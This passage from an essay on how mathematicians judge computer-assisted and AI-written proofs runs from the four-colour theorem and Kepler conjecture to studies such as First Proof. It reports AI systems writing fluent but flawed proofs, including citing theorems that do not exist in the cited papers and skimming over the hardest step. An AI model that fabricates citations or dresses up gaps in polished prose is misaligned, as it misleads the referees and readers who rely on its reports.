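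Haken took a position close to Teller's. In a 1978 lecture that Gamburd quotes, he said that a computer run is a physical experiment and so certainly can't be part of a proof. He said the proof is the sequence of logical steps, which the computer could have printed on perhaps 30,000 pages if anyone had wanted to see it. He added that people could do the work by hand, but less reliably, and that each configuration with a ring of 14 would take them about 3,000 hours.

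Tymoczko's critics seem right that mathematicians already depended on evidence of this kind, as when they believe a proof because a journal has published it. But in practice, a reader who doubts a step in a published proof can usually work through it herself, whereas she needs another program to check step 3 in the argument above.

Replication guards against programming errors only if it uses a separately written program. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a program has a bug that makes it wrongly confirm the result. Running it ten times leaves that risk unchanged, because the bug will be there every time. If two teams write separate programs, each with a 5 per cent risk, and their errors are independent, the chance that both wrongly confirm the result is only 0.25 per cent. Mathematicians could therefore reasonably trust the theorem more after a successful replication, even if they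 like the new proof no better than the old one.

### Refereeing the Kepler conjecture

The same issues arose when Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998. Johannes Kepler had claimed in 1611 that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the one grocers use for oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74 per cent, of the space. Hales, with help from his student Samuel Ferguson, reduced the problem to several thousand possible arrangements of spheres around a central one. He used a computer to rule out every arrangement that might have beaten Kepler's packing. This meant solving about 100,000 linear programs, problems of finding the largest or smallest value of a quantity under simple constraints. The proof consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

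The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned a panel of 12 referees led by Gábor Fejes Tóth. After about four years, they reported that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. They had run out of energy. Benzmüller (2019), in *What is a proof?*, writes that they "surrendered". The *Annals* published a shortened version in 2005, and another journal published the full text the following year.

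The editors of the *Annals* also set conditions for computer-assisted proofs. The theorem had to be exceptionally important, and the authors had to make their code and output public. Referees would check the human part in the usual way, but they didn't have to check the computer part line by line. Instead, they would examine how the authors had tried to prevent errors, such as by tracking upper and lower bounds to control rounding, writing code clear enough for others to see that it does what the authors claim, and repeating calculations to guard against hardware faults. None of these conditions concerned elegance or explanation.

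Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture received far more scrutiny than most papers, which usually get a single report on correctness. Unease about computers may have been part of the reason, but the conjecture was also nearly 400 years old and the proof was exceptionally long.

Hales wasn't satisfied with 99 per cent certainty either, so in 2003 he started the Flyspeck project to produce a formal proof of Kepler's conjecture. He and 21 colleagues completed it in 2014 and published it in 2017. Gamburd quotes him as saying afterwards that the referees' opinion on whether the proof was correct "no longer matters". The formal proof made the result more certain, but it didn't give mathematicians a simpler reason to believe it.

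### A proof of 200 terabytes

People can at least read the text of Hales's proof. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek solved the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem with a proof so large that nobody could read more than a tiny part of it. The problem asks whether we can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour.

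The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can each be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple (a² + b² = c²) is all one colour, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. The first result is easy to verify, because a person can check every triple in the colouring the program found with a few lines of code. To prove the second, the program had to rule out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings of the longer list, a number with 2,356 digits. It split the problem into about a million parts and excluded huge numbers of colourings at once. The resulting proof took up almost 200 terabytes, and a separate program checked it. At one character per byte and 3,000 characters a minute, reading it without stopping would take about 127,000 years.

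Benzmüller says that many mathematicians reject this style of work and ask whether it is "still maths". They can ask that without doubting that 7,825 is the right number. He also points out that the result might have no short, intuitive proof, in which case mathematicians who wait for one would never accept it.

### What each explanation predicts

If people doubted the four-colour theorem because they couldn't check the proof, they should have doubted the unchecked parts most and become less doubtful after replication and formal proof, even if the proof stayed ugly. If they doubted it because the proof was ugly, replication by an equally ugly method should have made little difference, and greater use of computers should have increased their doubts.

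The best evidence about the doubts comes from Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas, who decided in 1993 to satisfy themselves that the theorem was true. In *The Four-Colour Theorem* (1997), they wrote that mathematicians had not fully accepted the Appel–Haken proof, for two reasons. Nobody could verify the computer part by hand, which they thought might be a necessary evil. They found it more disturbing that the part meant for checking by hand was so complicated and tedious that, as far as they knew, no one had checked all of it independently. They did not list ugliness or a failure to explain the theorem as a reason.

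Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas tried to read Appel and Haken's proof of the four color theorem but soon gave up. They spent a year producing their own proof, using the same general approach. They used a computer to test the configurations, as Appel and Haken had, but also wrote out the argument for unavoidability in a form that a computer could check in minutes. They made the programs and data public. Giving computers more to do was a sensible way to remove doubts about the proof if they were worried about checking, but not if the main problem was distaste for computers.

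Steinberger's *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) gave another proof of the four-color theorem, in which every configuration is reducible in the same direct way as Birkhoff's diamond. Using only configurations of this kind made the list of them longer.

| Proof | Configurations | Discharging rules | Largest ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appel and Haken | 1,482 | 487 | 14 |
| Robertson and colleagues | 633 | 32 | 14 |
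| Steinberger | 2,822 | 42 | 16 |

Gonthier, in *Formal Proof*, explains that mathematicians could check the text of the 1997 proof by reading it but could not check its code in the same way. Running the code again wouldn't reveal a programmer's mistake. In 2000 he and his colleagues began by formally proving part of the code correct. They then realised that their statement of what the code was meant to do could be wrong, so they formalised the entire proof, finishing in 2005. They used the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, which Toft and Jensen, in *Problem 2.1*, describe as general software for checking proofs, not a program written for the four-colour theorem. In *The Four Colour Theorem*, Gonthier says that people now need to review only the statement of the theorem, because Coq checks the other 99.8 per cent.

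Mathematicians' doubts seem to have faded. The website Theorem of the Day describes the theorem as established beyond doubt but adds that a deep understanding of graph colouring "still eludes us". Cook writes in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* that everyone is satisfied the theorem is true, but that no proof lets a reader see why. People came to accept the theorem while still complaining that nobody had explained it, which is what we would expect if checking was the main obstacle.

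It is less clear which event changed their minds. The 1997 proof was simpler as well as easier to check, and Gonthier calls it elegant, so taste could have contributed to its success. The formal proof is a better test of whether checking mattered, because it greatly improved the checking without giving mathematicians a short explanation of the theorem. But by 2005 many of them may already have been convinced. Younger mathematicians had also grown up with computers, and might have trusted the original proof more than their teachers did. Nobody seems to have surveyed mathematicians before and after each proof. Mathematicians still don't all regard a computer calculation as part of a proof, and those in Weber and Czocher's study disagreed about one.

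McAllister offers a third possibility, that mathematicians will find computer-assisted proofs more attractive as such proofs succeed, just as physicists came to like quantum theory. If so, mathematicians should like these proofs more as they accept them more. Acceptance of the four-colour theorem's proof has grown much more than liking for it, although McAllister would expect tastes to take decades to change.

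### Did distaste delay acceptance?

Mathematicians can also err by rejecting a valid proof because it is ugly. The Appel–Haken proof looks like an example. Robertson and colleagues still reported doubts about it some 20 years after it was announced, whereas Kempe's neat but invalid proof had gone unchallenged for 11 years.

The *Illinois Journal of Mathematics*, however, published Appel and Haken's proof in December 1977, only 17 months after they announced it. They helped choose the referees. Frank Allaire, a rival who had been close to solving the problem himself, refereed the part on reducibility, and Appel spent much of a sabbatical in France going through the discharging argument with Jean Mayer. William Tutte, a leading graph theorist, had written two years earlier that the method seemed very unlikely to work, but he endorsed the proof as soon as he heard about it.

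Those who remained doubtful had some good reasons. The problem had a long history of false proofs, including one in 1971. Yoshio Shimamoto had shown that the theorem would follow if a single configuration, later known as the horseshoe, was reducible in the direct way. Heesch recognised it as one he had already listed as reducible, and rumours of a solution spread around the world. Then a 26-hour computer run showed that it was not reducible in that way.

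In the early 1980s, new rumours spread that the Appel–Haken proof contained a serious error. They probably began when a German student, Ulrich Schmidt, found a mistake that took Haken two weeks to correct. According to Wilson, nobody has found a significant error in the proof, but a mathematician who heard the rumours had no quick way to check them.

Ugliness may still have caused some of the delay indirectly. Robertson and colleagues gave up checking the original proof partly because it was so tedious, and other mathematicians presumably never started. If fewer people are willing to check an unpleasant proof, doubts about it will last longer, even if nobody treats its ugliness as evidence that it is wrong. This effect would be hard to distinguish from that of length and complexity, which make a proof both less pleasant and harder to check.

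Mathematicians who judged the two approaches by elegance would probably have preferred Shimamoto's, which needed only one configuration instead of nearly 2,000. But his whole proof failed when that configuration, the horseshoe, did, whereas Appel and Haken could usually replace a failed configuration with others. Just before they announced their result, Appel's daughter Laurel checked the 700 pages of detailed working and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typographical. She corrected all but about 50 of the mistakes herself, and Haken recalled that fixing the rest took five days.

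## What makes a proof written by an AI system harder for people to judge?

Anyone who opened Appel and Haken's proof could see how laborious it was, but a proof from a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can look neat and confidently written whether or not it is correct.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection that includes textbooks and research papers. The model learns what proofs usually look like, including the notation, the order of the steps and phrases such as "it follows easily". Developers then reward it for outputs that reach the right answer or pass some other check. This makes mistakes rarer, but the model can still write a bad argument in the same style as a good one. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls generative AI "ungrounded" because it optimises for output that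 looks satisfactory and not for what that appearance is supposed to indicate.

Polish used to be some evidence that a human-written proof was correct. It takes years to learn to write a well-organised paper in a field's notation, and someone who has spent those years seldom makes elementary mistakes. A careless author can now get the same polish from a language model in minutes. If flawed proofs look as good as correct ones, then by Bayes' rule a proof's appearance is no evidence that it is correct, as in the earlier example of 1,000 proofs.

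### A program whose prose followed its reasoning

Computers could write human-sounding proofs before language models existed, but the method tied the prose to the mathematics. *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (Ganesalingam and Gowers, 2013) described a program that solved elementary problems and wrote up the solutions in English. A template turned each step of its reasoning into a sentence or two, and a second pass removed repetition. The text therefore followed the program's actual steps in order.

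To test the write-ups, they asked an undergraduate and a PhD student to prove the same five theorems, without telling them why. They posted these ten proofs and the program's five on Gowers's blog and invited readers to comment and to rate them for clarity and style. Nobody suspected that a program had written any of them. In a second test, they told readers that a program had written one of the three proofs of each theorem and asked them to vote on which. Each theorem drew at least 300 votes. About half the voters chose correctly, compared with the third expected from guessing, and slightly under half of those who chose correctly said they were certain.

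The test was informal, and the program was at a disadvantage because many voters noticed that exactly one proof of each theorem ended with "we are done". Voters were judging style and authorship, and nobody asked them to find mistakes.

Readers disliked how the program spelled out a step in its proof that the overlap of two open sets is open. A set is open if every point in it has some safe distance, within which all other points also belong to the set. Suppose a point lies in both sets, with a safe distance of η in one and θ in the other. Then the smaller of η and θ is safe for the overlap. A person would usually just state this choice, but the program first worked out what conditions the distance had to meet. Readers preferred the human write-ups for most of the theorems. So readers can find a proof less pleasant because it shows how the author or program arrived at an idea.

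### Neat proofs that are wrong

Klowden and Tao wrote in March 2026 that mathematics generated by AI can look "superficially flawless" while containing fundamental mistakes, such as the claim that all odd numbers are prime. Students learn that this claim is false long before they can write like researchers, so a referee reading fluent, technical prose would not normally look for such a mistake. The "smell" test that experienced mathematicians use works partly because people who reason badly also tend to write badly, but language models can write fluently even when their reasoning is wrong.

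In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) noticed that language models often produced elegant-looking but incorrect proofs when they failed to solve a problem. They had 13 models write full solutions to 382 competition problems at high-school level, and used another AI model to compare the solutions on qualities such as which of two relied less on heavy calculation. Because of the elegant-looking but incorrect proofs, they included only correct solutions in their main comparisons, then repeated the analysis with the incorrect ones included.

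Including incorrect solutions changed the results a good deal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93 per cent of the problems, and a weaker model, Step-3.5-Flash, solved 34 per cent. When both had correct solutions, the ratings imply that the judge would pick GPT-5.6 Sol's as lighter on calculation about 76 per cent of the time. With all solutions included, it would pick Step-3.5-Flash's about 65 per cent of the time. The weaker model's incorrect solutions often looked simple because they gave high-level arguments that left out the hard work. With incorrect solutions included, the five most accurate models did worse in 18 of 20 such comparisons of quality, and the other eight did better in 26 of 32.

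For these solutions, a reader who trusted the argument that was easier to read would often have trusted the worse one. But the judge was an AI model, and a mathematician might not have been fooled by the vague arguments. Solutions to competition problems are also much shorter than research papers.

Elementary errors seem to be getting rarer in the best systems. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examined assessments of ten research results that OpenAI had published and found no confirmed substantive error remaining in the main results. It also warned that some gaps remain open and that people have not independently reconstructed every informal proof. OpenAI chose which results to publish, so these results can't be used to estimate how often its models are wrong. Even if errors become rarer, readers can't pick out the flawed proofs by their style if a model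 gives all its proofs the same polish.

### Correct proofs that have no smell

A correct proof can also be hard to judge. Klowden and Tao describe a deductive core, which a computer can check, surrounded by a "penumbra" of other reasoning. That reasoning covers why the argument works, whether it would work elsewhere, why anyone would try it, and how a reader might rebuild it from basic principles. People tend to include some of this in their proofs without planning to. An AI system trained only to produce formally correct proofs has no such tendency, so Klowden and Tao expect that it could produce "odorless" proofs, which resemble good human ones and pass every check but give little insight.

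The way AI systems are trained may make their proofs harder for people to judge. Developers can reward a model for correct deductions because a program can check them, but no program can easily check whether a proof conveys the right intuition. Mathematicians also leave most of their trial and error out of published proofs, so a model has little text from which to learn how to describe it.

Klowden and Tao's example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that solved problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A computer verified its solutions, but they contained many redundant or inexplicable steps. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in a formal language, so nobody would have expected them to read like a textbook, and the example is two years old, which is a long time in this field. The proofs are still a clear case of correctness without elegance.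 Klowden and Tao suggest that such systems may separate correctness from elegance even further.

A referee puzzled by a human author's proof can ask the author questions, as Nick Katz did with Wiles. Tao reports that a website for problems posed by Paul Erdős already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs. For a substantial number of them, no expert has volunteered to vouch for the argument, and some submitters have said they aren't qualified to. A reader could question the AI system instead, but its answer might be as polished and unreliable as the proof. Tao adds that current systems reveal little about how they found their solutions.

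### Proofs that are too smooth

Tao thinks a proof can be "too slickly written", so that the routine steps and the difficult ones seem equally easy to digest. When a person writes a proof, the parts she struggled with usually retain what he calls natural friction. She may apologise for a technical passage, prove one lemma with unusual care, change notation, or leave a paragraph she has obviously rewritten several times. Readers can tell from these signs where to slow down. Typos, clumsy phrasing and poor organisation are artificial friction, which slows readers down for no good reason. An AI system that polishes a proof may remove both kinds of friction.

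He illustrates this with a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, which he covered with frustrated notes when he was young. By struggling through such papers, he learned how Bourgain thought, and he eventually sought out Bourgain's papers.

Tao mainly worries that people will learn less from smooth proofs. But friction should matter for checking too, because referees use signs of difficulty to decide what to read closely. If every paragraph of a 70-page proof has the same confident tone, a referee must work out from the mathematics alone which ten pages deserve most of her time.

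There are reasons for doubt. The Bourgain story is one very successful mathematician's memory, and other students may have given up on the same papers. Hard-to-read fonts did not make people reason better, although they are artificial friction, which Tao doesn't claim is useful. More basically, an author can leave natural friction only where she noticed a difficulty, which is often but not always where the mistake is. Kempe, for example, seems to have thought that his two colour swaps were safe, so he had no reason to apologise for them.

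Tao says that AI systems' spelling, grammar and formatting are nearly perfect, but that their writing still very often dwells on trivialities and rushes through, or even obscures, the most interesting and novel parts. This may be worse for a checker than uniformly smooth writing, because if she assumes that an author gives the most space to the hardest steps, she will concentrate on the wrong ones.

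### Proofs that take an unfamiliar route

Many mathematicians complain that AI proofs are strange or tedious. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for a measurable difference in style. They had three language models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, the Greek textbook that builds geometry and number theory from a few definitions and assumptions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proved the full set three times, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so once each. For each proposition, the model received the statement and a list of the earlier results and basic principles it could use, but not Euclid's proof. The researchers then compared the model's citations with those in Thomas Heath's English translation.

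They used the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of sources that two proofs share divided by the number that at least one of them cites:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one proof cites four sources, another cites three, and they share two, then they cite five different sources in total and their similarity is 2/5, or 0.4. Similarity ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists.

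The three Opus runs had an average similarity of about 0.68 with each other, but only about 0.37 with Heath's text. The main difference was that the models cited basic principles more often. About 40 per cent of Opus's citations were to definitions, postulates (such as that we can draw a line between any two points) and common notions (such as that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other), compared with 13 per cent of Heath's.

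| Proofs | Average words | Citations per proof | Share citing definitions, postulates or common notions | Proofs by a different route from Heath's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heath's Euclid | 314 | 4 | 13% | n/a |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (three runs) | 568 | 8 | 40% | 27% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 702 | more than 10 | 40% | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 375 | more than 10 | 48% | 35% |

For Proposition 18 of Book V, the similarity between Euclid's proof and the AI proof was zero. Euclid argues by contradiction from three earlier theorems about ratios, while the AI proof verifies the result directly from the definition of equal ratios. Li and colleagues call the AI proof's style "building from the ground up". When Opus took a different route from Euclid, nearly half the sources that only Opus cited were ones that Euclid's cited theorems depended on, so Opus was rebuilding part of what those theorems already provided.

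Some of the difference probably comes from how the researchers recorded citations. They told the models to list everything they used, whereas Heath often leaves a postulate or common notion unstated, and his text never cites many of Euclid's 132 definitions. About two-thirds of Opus's proofs followed the same argument as Heath's and differed only in how finely they cited their sources. But even when Li and colleagues counted only citations of earlier theorems, the models tended to cite theorems from further back.

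The comparison also lacks a second human author. If two people independently proved all of Euclid, their proofs might have a similarity of 0.4, and then the models' proofs would be no more unusual than another person's. The three runs that agreed closely came from a single model, although the researchers report that proofs from different models also resembled each other more than they resembled Heath's.

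Nobody gave these proofs to readers, so we can only guess how their style affects judgement. Someone who reads line by line may welcome a proof that works from definitions, because she has to trust less earlier material. Someone who reads in modules would find it harder, because she can see at a glance what a section does if it uses a familiar theorem, but not if it takes ten small steps. The problem could be greater in research, since the share of Opus's proofs that took a different route from Heath's rose from 10 to 69 per cent as Heath's proofs got longer.

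Petrov and colleagues grouped correct solutions to competition problems by technique and found that 24 per cent of the AI solutions matched none of the human solutions they had collected. In geometry, models often used coordinates or trigonometry instead of a picture and a clever observation. But 31 per cent of the human solutions matched none of the AI ones, and the human collection was incomplete, so these figures show that models and people have different habits, not that the models had found new mathematics.

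### Intermediate claims that save no work

People usually shorten a long proof by proving an intermediate claim once and then using it several times. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) measured how well AI systems do this in formal proofs by comparing 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics with mathlib, the main library for the proof assistant Lean. Volunteers have built and edited mathlib over many years.

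Suppose an intermediate claim has a proof of p steps and the main proof uses it u times. Without the claim, an author would have to write out those p steps u times. Stating it once saves (u − 1)p steps, and in Aryal's measure naming it and referring to it costs u + 1, so the claim makes the proof shorter when

(u − 1)p > u + 1

With p = 30 and u = 3, the claim saves 60 steps and adds 4. If the proof uses it only once, the claim saves no steps and just adds length.

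He found that intermediate claims made 40 per cent of OpenAI's proofs longer, compared with 13 per cent of mathlib's. He also calculated how much shorter each proof could be if it proved every repeated piece only once. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31 per cent of the possible reduction and mathlib's achieved 73 per cent. Automated tools that write long stretches of proof by themselves accounted for some of that gap. Among proofs that used no such tools, the figures were 55 and 86 per cent.

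A longer proof isn't always harder to read, and an intermediate claim that is used only once can still help a reader by breaking up the argument. Most intermediate claims in mathlib are used only once. Mathlib is also an unusually tidy standard for comparison, because its editors shorten and rewrite proofs before accepting them. Aryal found that the proofs in two research projects written by people were about as long as OpenAI's and left as many assumptions unused. The only clear difference was that the AI proofs had more intermediate claims, at 1.2 per 100 steps compared with 0.64. Some of what mathematicians dislike in AI proofs may therefore be common to all unedited first drafts.

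### Opposite risks for a reader

Smooth text and tedious text probably lead readers to make different mistakes. If a proof reads too easily, a referee may accept steps she should have questioned. Her response bias becomes more lenient, and flawed proofs get through. If a proof is long, strange and full of trivial detail, she may give up or never start, leaving a valid proof unaccepted, as happened with some readers of Appel and Haken's proof. She may also skim the tedious parts, miss an error there and accept a flawed proof.

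A single AI proof can be tedious in the trivial parts and too quick in the crucial ones, as Tao describes. A reader who has worked through three pages of obvious algebra may be relieved rather than suspicious when the next lemma takes two lines.

It is hard to make AI-written proofs more concise without making them less complete. Petrov and colleagues measured wordiness by asking a strong model to shorten each proof as far as it could without changing the logic. Proofs by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were on average 3.5 times as long as the shortened versions. But when the researchers told models to write more concisely, accuracy fell by a median of 5.5 percentage points with a mild instruction and 10.9 with a strong one. The models had started to skip difficult steps or assert them without proof.

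### Can AI systems learn to write better proofs?

These may be problems with today's systems that better training will solve. Tao expects AI exposition to improve considerably, and Gamburd reports that Gowers regards poor write-ups as a temporary annoyance. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Its first readers had to decipher it more than read it. The mathematician Scott Armstrong reportedly expected people to understand it within weeks, which would mean that understanding came after the proof instead of before it.

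Some of the latest evidence supports the optimists. In the competition study, three of the most accurate models had the highest ratings on four of the five measures of quality, and nearly every model changed its style in the direction the researchers requested. Tao describes an independent test called First Proof, in which experts refereed AI solutions to ten unpublished research problems for correctness and exposition. For seven of the problems, the referees considered at least one solution essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions.

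Software can also help readers with a proof that already exists. *Explorable Proofs* (2026) tested an interactive format that links a written proof to a formal representation of it. After using this format, participants wrote descriptions of a proof that an instructor consistently preferred, and they answered other questions about the proofs more correctly. These results are better evidence than ratings of style because they measure what readers understood, but they don't show whether readers would have noticed a false step.

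Other results suggest that the quality of AI proofs won't improve automatically. In the competition study, models that solve more problems don't reliably write better proofs. Apart from the ability to use a requested technique, the measures of quality correlated only weakly with accuracy, at between 0.2 and 0.4. Li and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions over basic principles, but this had a negligible effect on how closely its citations matched Heath's. Changing how they presented the earlier theorems helped a little, but 42 to 48 per cent of its citations were still to basic principles. They think that training on human proofs, or rewarding models for citing established results, might work where instructions failed.

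If developers train a model on readers' ratings of clarity, it may learn to write proofs that seem clear whether or not readers understand them. In the experiment with Cantor's proof, students' sense of having understood was only a rough guide to how they did on a test. Ratings could also favour slicker text, since the blog readers in 2013 marked down a program for showing how it arrived at its choices. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes Gowers's emphasis on the steps by which a proof is discovered, which authors commonly leave out of the finished version. A better target might be whether readers can find errors or explain the main idea afterwards, but measuring this takes far more work.

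According to the same survey, the mathematician Martin Hairer recommends that in the meantime authors attack AI-generated arguments as an opponent would, trace their sources, rewrite the arguments in their own words, and disclose any use of AI that affects the mathematics. Someone who rewrites a proof has to decide which steps are hard, and will probably leave some natural friction in the text. Rewriting also gives referees a person to question. But it takes an expert's time, and Tao expects AI systems to produce verified proofs faster than anyone can make them readable.

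## How well do people check proofs written by AI systems?

An expert who spends days on an AI-written proof can still reach the wrong verdict. The most detailed record of experts checking such proofs comes from First Proof, the project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems they have solved but not yet published.

### A proof that experts first believed

In the first batch of *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten and posted its attempts on 14 February. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that, based on feedback from experts, at least six of the attempts, including the one at problem 2, had a high chance of being correct (quoted in The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet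 for AI*).

By 20 February, the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians had persuaded OpenAI that the proof in that attempt was wrong after all (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). The company still thought the other five were probably right.

So the experts OpenAI consulted seem to have missed the flaw in this proof. But we don't know who they were, how long they had, or whether any of them read it closely. OpenAI called the work a fast sprint and admitted that its process was less clean than a controlled evaluation. For some problems, people picked the best of several attempts, or had the model expand parts of a proof after experts commented on it.

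Nature reported that the First Proof team never officially verified the results, so nobody can work out an error rate from this batch. In the organisers' own trials, AI systems produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct, according to Scientific American. The mathematician Daniel Litt estimated that the models had together solved about eight, and had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes errors such as citing a known result as if it were stronger than it is, and making a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. A referee who checks the plan of a proof and skims the routine parts could easily miss either error.

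### Thirty specialists and 39 solutions

The organisers ran and graded the next batch themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten new problems to four AI systems, which had 24 hours and no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses built by academic teams. A harness is a program that calls existing models many times and has them check their own work. ProofCouncil came mainly from ETH Zurich, Moonshot from UCLA and Momus from Princeton. A technical fault left ProofCouncil without an answer to problem 6, so there were 39 solutions.

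Thirty specialists, suggested by the people who set the problems, graded the solutions at a two-day meeting at Harvard. Two or three of them read each solution without knowing which system had written it. They gave most weight to correctness and chose one of four grades. A solution was "essentially flawless" if any remaining complaints were about style, and needed "minor revisions" if it had a few errors the author could readily correct. It needed "major revisions" if fixing a flaw would take significant work, and deserved rejection if its strategy was not clearly salvageable.

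The organisers told referees who hesitated between minor and major revisions to imagine a mathematician who knew the field making the correction. If they would trust it without anyone reviewing it, the revisions were minor. The organisers also told referees that a comprehensible, correct solution should get at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. The editors then read the reports and settled on one grade.

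| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (9 solutions) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot (10) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (10) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Princeton Momus (10) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The top two grades counted as passes, and 17 of the 39 solutions passed, covering seven of the ten problems. Momus's results may understate its ability, since its developers found signs of a fault that had corrupted parts of its run.

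### What the referees caught

Problem 3 shows the sort of work the referees had to do. Imagine several coin tosses, each with probability p of success. Each toss has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The problem asks for which values of p the successful tosses always have a total weight of at least p with probability at least p. If there are three tosses of equal weight and p = 0.4, one success contributes only 1/3, so at least two tosses must succeed. The probability of that is

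3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

This is less than 0.4, so the inequality fails for p = 0.4. It may hold for every p up to 1/3, but the mathematicians who set the problem had proved it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ and in some special cases.

The UCLA harness and ChatGPT each tried to handle the range up to 1/3 with two lemmas presented as consequences of published work. The referees could not find the lemmas in the cited sources. They constructed a counterexample to one of UCLA's and noticed that a slightly weaker version of one of ChatGPT's was an unproved conjecture. They rejected both solutions. ProofCouncil proved less and did not give a complete answer, but what it proved was correct and partly new, and it passed.

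The answer to problem 4 also relied on a false citation. ChatGPT deduced it from a theorem that it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. Guth's paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was practically the statement ChatGPT had to prove. All three referees noticed. Many mathematicians say they trust a result because a journal published it, and a reader who trusted ChatGPT's citation for that reason would have found nothing wrong with the rest of the argument.

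ChatGPT's error in problem 5 was subtler. Its solution needed a property to hold for every starting state of a random process, and ChatGPT called this property the key point. But the result it cited proves the property only for almost every state, which allows exceptions as long as their total probability is zero. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a non-expert would have had difficulty isolating the mistake.

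Other errors were quick to find. Momus's solution to problem 4 included two inequalities about four-dimensional boxes. One referee considered scaling every side by a factor of c, which multiplies the left-hand sides by c⁴ and the right-hand sides by c⁵. Such inequalities can't hold at every size, so the referee could dismiss both without following the argument behind them.

The referees also had an advantage over someone checking a solution to an open problem, because people already knew the answers. Momus tried to prove false statements in problems 1 and 8, and the referees could reject those attempts partly because the statements were known to be false. If nobody had known this, the referees would have had to find the faulty step.

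First Proof also used the referees' verdicts as its standard of correctness, so we can count the errors the referees found but not the ones they missed. To measure how many they missed, the organisers would have needed to include some proofs with known errors.

### Did the referees agree?

The published summaries describe few disagreements about grades. Both referees of ProofCouncil's solution to problem 1 would have passed it. One recommended minor revisions because some statements were hard to understand. The other thought the solution essentially flawless, although its overview of the strategy was "at best misleading".

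ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8 relied on a claim that it described as known, but one of the citations it gave covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof. They agreed that proving it would take substantial work, but debated whether the solution needed major revisions or deserved rejection. The editors rejected the solution.

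First Proof's referees agreed far more than the mathematicians in the experiment on the integral of 1/x, 27 per cent of whom accepted an argument that the rest rejected. That experiment used a single argument with a debatable gap, whereas many of First Proof's rejected solutions had a false lemma or were openly incomplete. The referees also worked in the same building and could ask each other to clarify the mathematics, so their opinions were not fully independent. The rule about correct but badly written solutions removed another possible source of disagreement.

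The set is also too small to estimate how well anyone tells valid proofs from invalid ones. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) drew on it to build a test for AI checkers. It left out one system's solutions, which contained many errors, and filtered the rest, partly by whether the referees had agreed. That left 16 proofs, 13 flawed and three correct.

### Correctness and clarity

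Referees in the second batch commented on exposition but didn't grade it separately. Their comments suggest that a solution's clarity was a poor guide to whether it was correct.

| Solution | Grade | Referees' comments on the writing |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, ChatGPT | Minor revisions, for missing citations | Good, perhaps slightly better than a typical human solution |
| Problem 6, UCLA | Essentially flawless | Technical and unmotivated, so hard to check line by line |
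| Problem 6, ChatGPT | Essentially flawless | Not well written, with the underlying ideas stripped out |
| Problem 7, UCLA | Minor revisions | Far too long, and never defines a word it uses throughout |
| Problem 8, ChatGPT | Rejected | Lucid and readable, but the crucial step is missing |
| Problem 8, Momus | Rejected | Meandering, with sentences the referees could not parse |

ChatGPT's solution to problem 8 is the one most likely to deceive a hurried reader. It covers easy material at length but gives its hardest claim only one vague paragraph, which appeals to standard arguments and cites important but irrelevant books and papers. The referees still rejected it. UCLA's solution to problem 6 is correct, but a volunteer with less time might have given up on it.

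Clarity and correctness may still be connected. Momus wrote several of the most confusing solutions and failed most often. But this could be a fault of one system rather than a general pattern. The table also includes only solutions whose writing the referees described in some detail.

First Proof (2026) announced the results of a third batch on 14 October, and this time thirty reviewers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. An incorrect solution could get a negative score for correctness, while a blank or an admitted partial result got zero. A solution counted as correct if its average correctness score was at least 0.5. Of the five systems that took part, ProofCouncil solved nine problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven, a harness called MerLean four, Anthropic's Siege three, and Humanize, which used the open-weight model Kimi K3, none.

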